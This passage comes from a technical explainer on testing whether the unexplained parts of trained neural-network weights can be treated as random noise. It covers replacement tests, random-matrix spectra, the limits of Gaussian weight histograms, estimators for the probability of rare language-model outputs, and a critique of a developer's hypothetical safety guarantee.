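Adding the ones includes the real network with the 999 draws, for a total of a thousand networks. If R were a draw from the reference distribution, its error would be equally likely to have any rank among the thousand. If the 999 errors range from 0.02 to 0.31 and the real error is 0.35, then k is 0 and p is 0.001, because such a draw would have the largest error only once in a thousand times. If the real error were 0.12 and 411 draws had larger errors, p would be 0.412, which is no evidence against the assumption.

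Gross and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their experiment with residual matrices. The real error was about four standard deviations above the average draw. But they used only 100 draws, so p couldn't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. More draws would lower that limit.

The way the tester chose S can bias the comparison. If S contains the strongest patterns in W, R will have weaker patterns than a fresh draw. The tester therefore has to add each draw to S, split the sum again by the same rule, and compute the error from the new split. A tester who tries several kinds of error should also correct for that, for example by multiplying the smallest of 20 p-values by 20.

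### What a pass leaves open

A pass means that the real error is typical of the draws on the one kind of error that the tester measured. Suppose R contains a pattern that makes the network fail on one input in a billion. A test based on the average failure rate would almost certainly miss this pattern, and measuring the largest error over a million random inputs would probably miss it too.

Passing the test also gives little support to very small failure probabilities. A bound might imply that only one draw in a million from the reference distribution has an error above some limit. This can be correct for that distribution, but the test compares the distribution with only one real remainder. If training left a harmful pattern in one network out of ten, a randomly chosen network would still pass most of the time.

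Testing several networks from the same training procedure is more informative than testing one. If the assumption is right, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that twenty independently trained networks all have p-values below 0.5 would then be about one in a million, so a small but consistent excess of error would show up even if no single network failed the test.

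### Singular values of trained weights

It is cheaper to examine the weight matrices without running the network. Let X be a matrix with n rows and p columns, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ², and let c = p/n. As *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, for large matrices the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n (the squared singular values of X, divided by n) lie in a "bulk" between

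σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)².

The distribution of the eigenvalues within this range is called the Marchenko–Pastur law. With σ² = 1, the range is 0 to 4 for a square matrix and 0.25 to 2.25 for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns. The largest eigenvalue varies slightly around the upper edge, so an eigenvalue counts as an outlier only if it is clearly above that edge.

How well trained matrices fit the Marchenko–Pastur law varies greatly, even within one network. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) compares two matrices from a trained image classifier, ViT-B/16. One has 99.73% of its spectrum in the bulk and a fit error of 0.01, while the other has 73% in the bulk and a fit error of 0.74. Anyone writing a proof that used the same random model for both would be badly wrong about the second.

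In transformers, *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) finds the largest departures from the random prediction in later layers and in the query matrices, which help determine what the network attends to. The matrices that produce the attention layers' output stay closer to the prediction. Networks whose spectra still follow the law after training tend to perform worse because they have learned few new features, so a random model may best fit the least useful networks.

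The prover can easily handle a few outliers by moving them into the explained part. Heavy tails are harder because the eigenvalues thin out gradually, leaving no clear place to cut. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value and counts everything above the resulting edge as learned structure. It calls this cut-off approximate because trained weights are not random Gaussian matrices and may have heavy-tailed spectra.

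The bulk can also contain structure. According to *SETOL* (2025), adding some correlations to a random matrix produces a few large eigenvalues but leaves the rest of the spectrum looking the same. Weaker patterns may not produce any outliers. Suppose the rows of X have variance σ² in every direction except one, where it is θ. An outlier appears only if θ exceeds σ²(1 + √c). For a square matrix, the weights could have almost twice as much variance in one direction as in the others without producing an outlier.

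### Why a Gaussian histogram proves little

Several studies look at the distribution of individual weights. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) measures skewness and kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails are. A Gaussian has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The weights of the models the paper examines are close to both values, and it concludes that the weights "truly follow a Gaussian distribution".

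*WaterSIC* (2026) compares weights with a Gaussian using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the language model Llama-2-7B, most types of weight matrix are within 1% of a Gaussian in all 32 layers. The exceptions are the query and key matrices, which are sometimes closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Even a 1% gap can matter, because a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, and almost 168,000 of them could be far larger than expected under a Gaussian.

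*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) fits a Weibull curve to the middle 80% of weight magnitudes in 12 models from seven families. For the feed-forward (MLP) layers, the median shape parameter is always between 1.186 and 1.204. A Weibull curve drawn through the 10th and 90th percentiles of Gaussian magnitudes has a shape parameter of 1.20, so the middle of these distributions looks nearly Gaussian. The fit leaves out the largest 10% of weights, which may matter most for rare failures.

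None of these measurements tests independence, because a histogram doesn't record where each weight is in the matrix. If we sort 65,536 independent Gaussian numbers from largest to smallest and fill a 256-by-256 matrix with them row by row, the histogram, skewness and kurtosis don't change. But each row now contains nearly equal numbers, so every unit computes almost the same thing, the sum of the inputs multiplied by a constant that differs between units. The largest singular value rises from about 32 to almost 256.

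Training can also change a network greatly while barely changing the histogram of its weights. Ding compared the weights of five Pythia models before and after training. The weights in the feed-forward and attention-output matrices had moved far from their initial values and changed direction, but the shape of their distribution was nearly the same.

A change of coordinates can make structured weights look Gaussian. Some compression methods apply a random Hadamard transform, which replaces each weight with a randomly signed sum of many weights. *WaterSIC* points out that this makes the entries of the new matrix look more Gaussian. The transform preserves all the structure, since anyone who knows the signs can undo it.

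Shuffling the entries of a matrix separates the effect of their sizes from that of their arrangement. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) compares the spectra of shuffled layers with the Marchenko–Pastur law. An outlier that disappears after shuffling came from the arrangement of the weights, while one that remains probably comes from a few unusually large weights.

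### Links between layers and differences between seeds

Two matrices can each pass every test above and still be strongly related. Let W₁ be a 256-by-256 matrix of independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/256, and let W₂ be its transpose. Each matrix on its own has independent Gaussian entries. If the two matrices were independent of each other, the sum of the diagonal entries of W₂W₁ would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the sum is about 256. Wu and colleagues' proof for random MLPs would fail for this pair because it requires each layer to be independent of the earlier ones. To look for such dependence, a tester can replace the remainder in one layer at a time and leave the other layers as trained.

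*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) comes close to a replacement test of whole networks. It fits a Gaussian model to the weights of image classifiers with seven hidden layers, then draws new weights from the model. On CIFAR-10, the widest trained network is 92% accurate. With redrawn weights, its accuracy is 85%, or 89% after the final classifier is retrained. The remaining gap suggests that the model misses something training put into the weights. Each new layer must also be aligned with the one before it, so the layers can't be drawn independently. In narrower networks, the trained weights no longer seem to be Gaussian, and the model fits less well.

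The result of a test can also depend on the training seed. Of the 151 modular-addition networks that Yip and colleagues trained, only 100 had the matching frequencies that their explanation requires. Anyone who develops a reference distribution on one seed should test it on others. Ding's narrow range doesn't show how much results vary between seeds, because it comes from different models rather than repeated runs of the same training procedure.

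### Rare outputs of small language models

A prover can also fix the weights, treat the inputs as random, and make assumptions about the network's activations, the values it computes internally. Activations often look roughly Gaussian. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examines activations in Llama and GPT-2 on text about particular concepts, and finds an average skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3. Its normality test allows a gap of up to 10% between the cumulative distributions. That tolerance may be adequate for typical behaviour, but an event with probability one in a million depends on a part of the distribution that such a test can't check.

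Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested simple models of activations on rare events. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the lead researcher on random MLPs.) They estimated how often a transformer gives a particular token the highest score, or logit, and so outputs it. The transformers had one, two and four layers and were trained on web text and code. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random English words, with each token drawn independently.

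For each model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,536 times, so naive sampling would almost always return zero. They compared four other methods:

- **Gaussian logit difference** fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.
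- **Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD)** splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from every sample with the second part from every other sample. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.
- **Independent-token importance sampling** makes tokens that seem to favour the target more common in the input.
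- **Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling** takes a random walk towards inputs that favour the target, and can find combinations of tokens that work together.

Importance sampling corrects for the altered inputs by weighting each one by p(x)/q(x), its original probability divided by its new probability. For example, if the inputs that trigger the target have a total probability of 10⁻⁷ and the new distribution makes each of them 100,000 times more likely, they make up about 1% of samples. Weighting each of them by 1/100,000 brings the estimate back to about 10⁻⁷.

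The table shows each method's average loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
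| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Gaussian model was barely better than a constant guess. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk, explains that a Gaussian fitted to the body of the logit distribution did not capture its tails. QLD did better, but using many more samples did not close the gap with importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining gap to QLD's independence assumption, since more samples would have removed the other main source of error.

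Importance sampling did best because it needs no model of the activations. It finds real inputs that produce the target token, and Wu and Hilton know the exact probability of each input. This works only if a search can find such inputs. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, no search could find an input with a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would still give a good estimate of that output's probability. QLD is also a limited test of mechanistic estimation because it models only the final activations. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) describes a broader class of estimators that follow activations through the whole network, and presents methods like QLD as simplified versions.

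The ranking also depends on how the methods are scored. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. They did this partly because their loss is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that allows zeros, and fixed a bug in QLD. QLD's estimates were usually too high, but it beat both versions of importance sampling on all three models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

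Parulekar and Liu's own method starts with 2,000 activation vectors. It keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept gives the estimated probability, so an event with probability one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The copies have to follow an assumed distribution of activations, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that distribution matches the real one.

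Parulekar and Liu tested the assumption on 12 rare tokens in the two-layer model with hexadecimal inputs. With a Gaussian distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the heaviest-tailed distribution they tried, none were. The choice made little difference for two other input distributions, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem with the Gaussian. With a moderately heavy-tailed distribution, 8% of the hexadecimal estimates were still far too low. This fell to zero when they stopped treating the coordinates as independent and let them take extreme values together.

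The true probabilities are also uncertain, because they are measured by sampling. An event with probability one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain errors of a factor of 1,000.

### Judging a guarantee line by line

Suppose a developer publishes this guarantee for a language model:

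1. "Except with probability one in a million, the model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one prompt in a million."
2. "Our proof treats the unexplained part of the weights as independent Gaussian noise with the variance we measured."
3. "After deriving the bound, we trained 50 models and released the one with the best benchmark scores."
4. "Every weight matrix is within 1% of a Gaussian, and a replacement test with 999 draws gave p = 0.4."

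The guarantee contains two probabilities. The first is the failure rate, which is an average over prompts, but the developer doesn't state which distribution the prompts come from. The second is over random draws of the unexplained weights, so it describes a collection of hypothetical networks. The released model may be one of the exceptions for which the guarantee fails.

The developer chose the distribution after looking at the weights, and also decided which part of the weights counted as explained. With enough freedom in choosing that part, the developer could make almost any remainder look random. It would be better to make both choices using other networks from the same training procedure, then apply them unchanged to the released model.

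**Did anyone select the weights after deriving the bound?** The developer chose one model out of 50. By the union bound, this raises the failure probability from one in a million to at most 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. This assumes that the unexplained weights of all 50 models were drawn from the Gaussian, but training selected those weights too. If training leaves a harmful pattern in 1% of models, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 has it. The benchmark scores might not reveal which one, so the released model could easily have a 1% chance of being harmful, 10,000 times the original one-in-a-million figure.

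The 1% figure describes histograms, so it provides no evidence of independence. The replacement test is more relevant, but its value depends on which error the developer measured. Suppose they compared the average loss on 10,000 prompts, which is too few to expect even one dangerous answer. The result p = 0.4 would show that the model's average loss is unremarkable, but it would not test the claim about dangerous answers.

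The developer could get the same two numbers without any assumption about the weights by testing the released model on 13.8 million fresh random prompts. If the model gives no dangerous answers, its failure rate is below one in a million, with at most a one-in-a-million chance that the test was misleading. The prompts would still have to come from the distribution the model will face in use.
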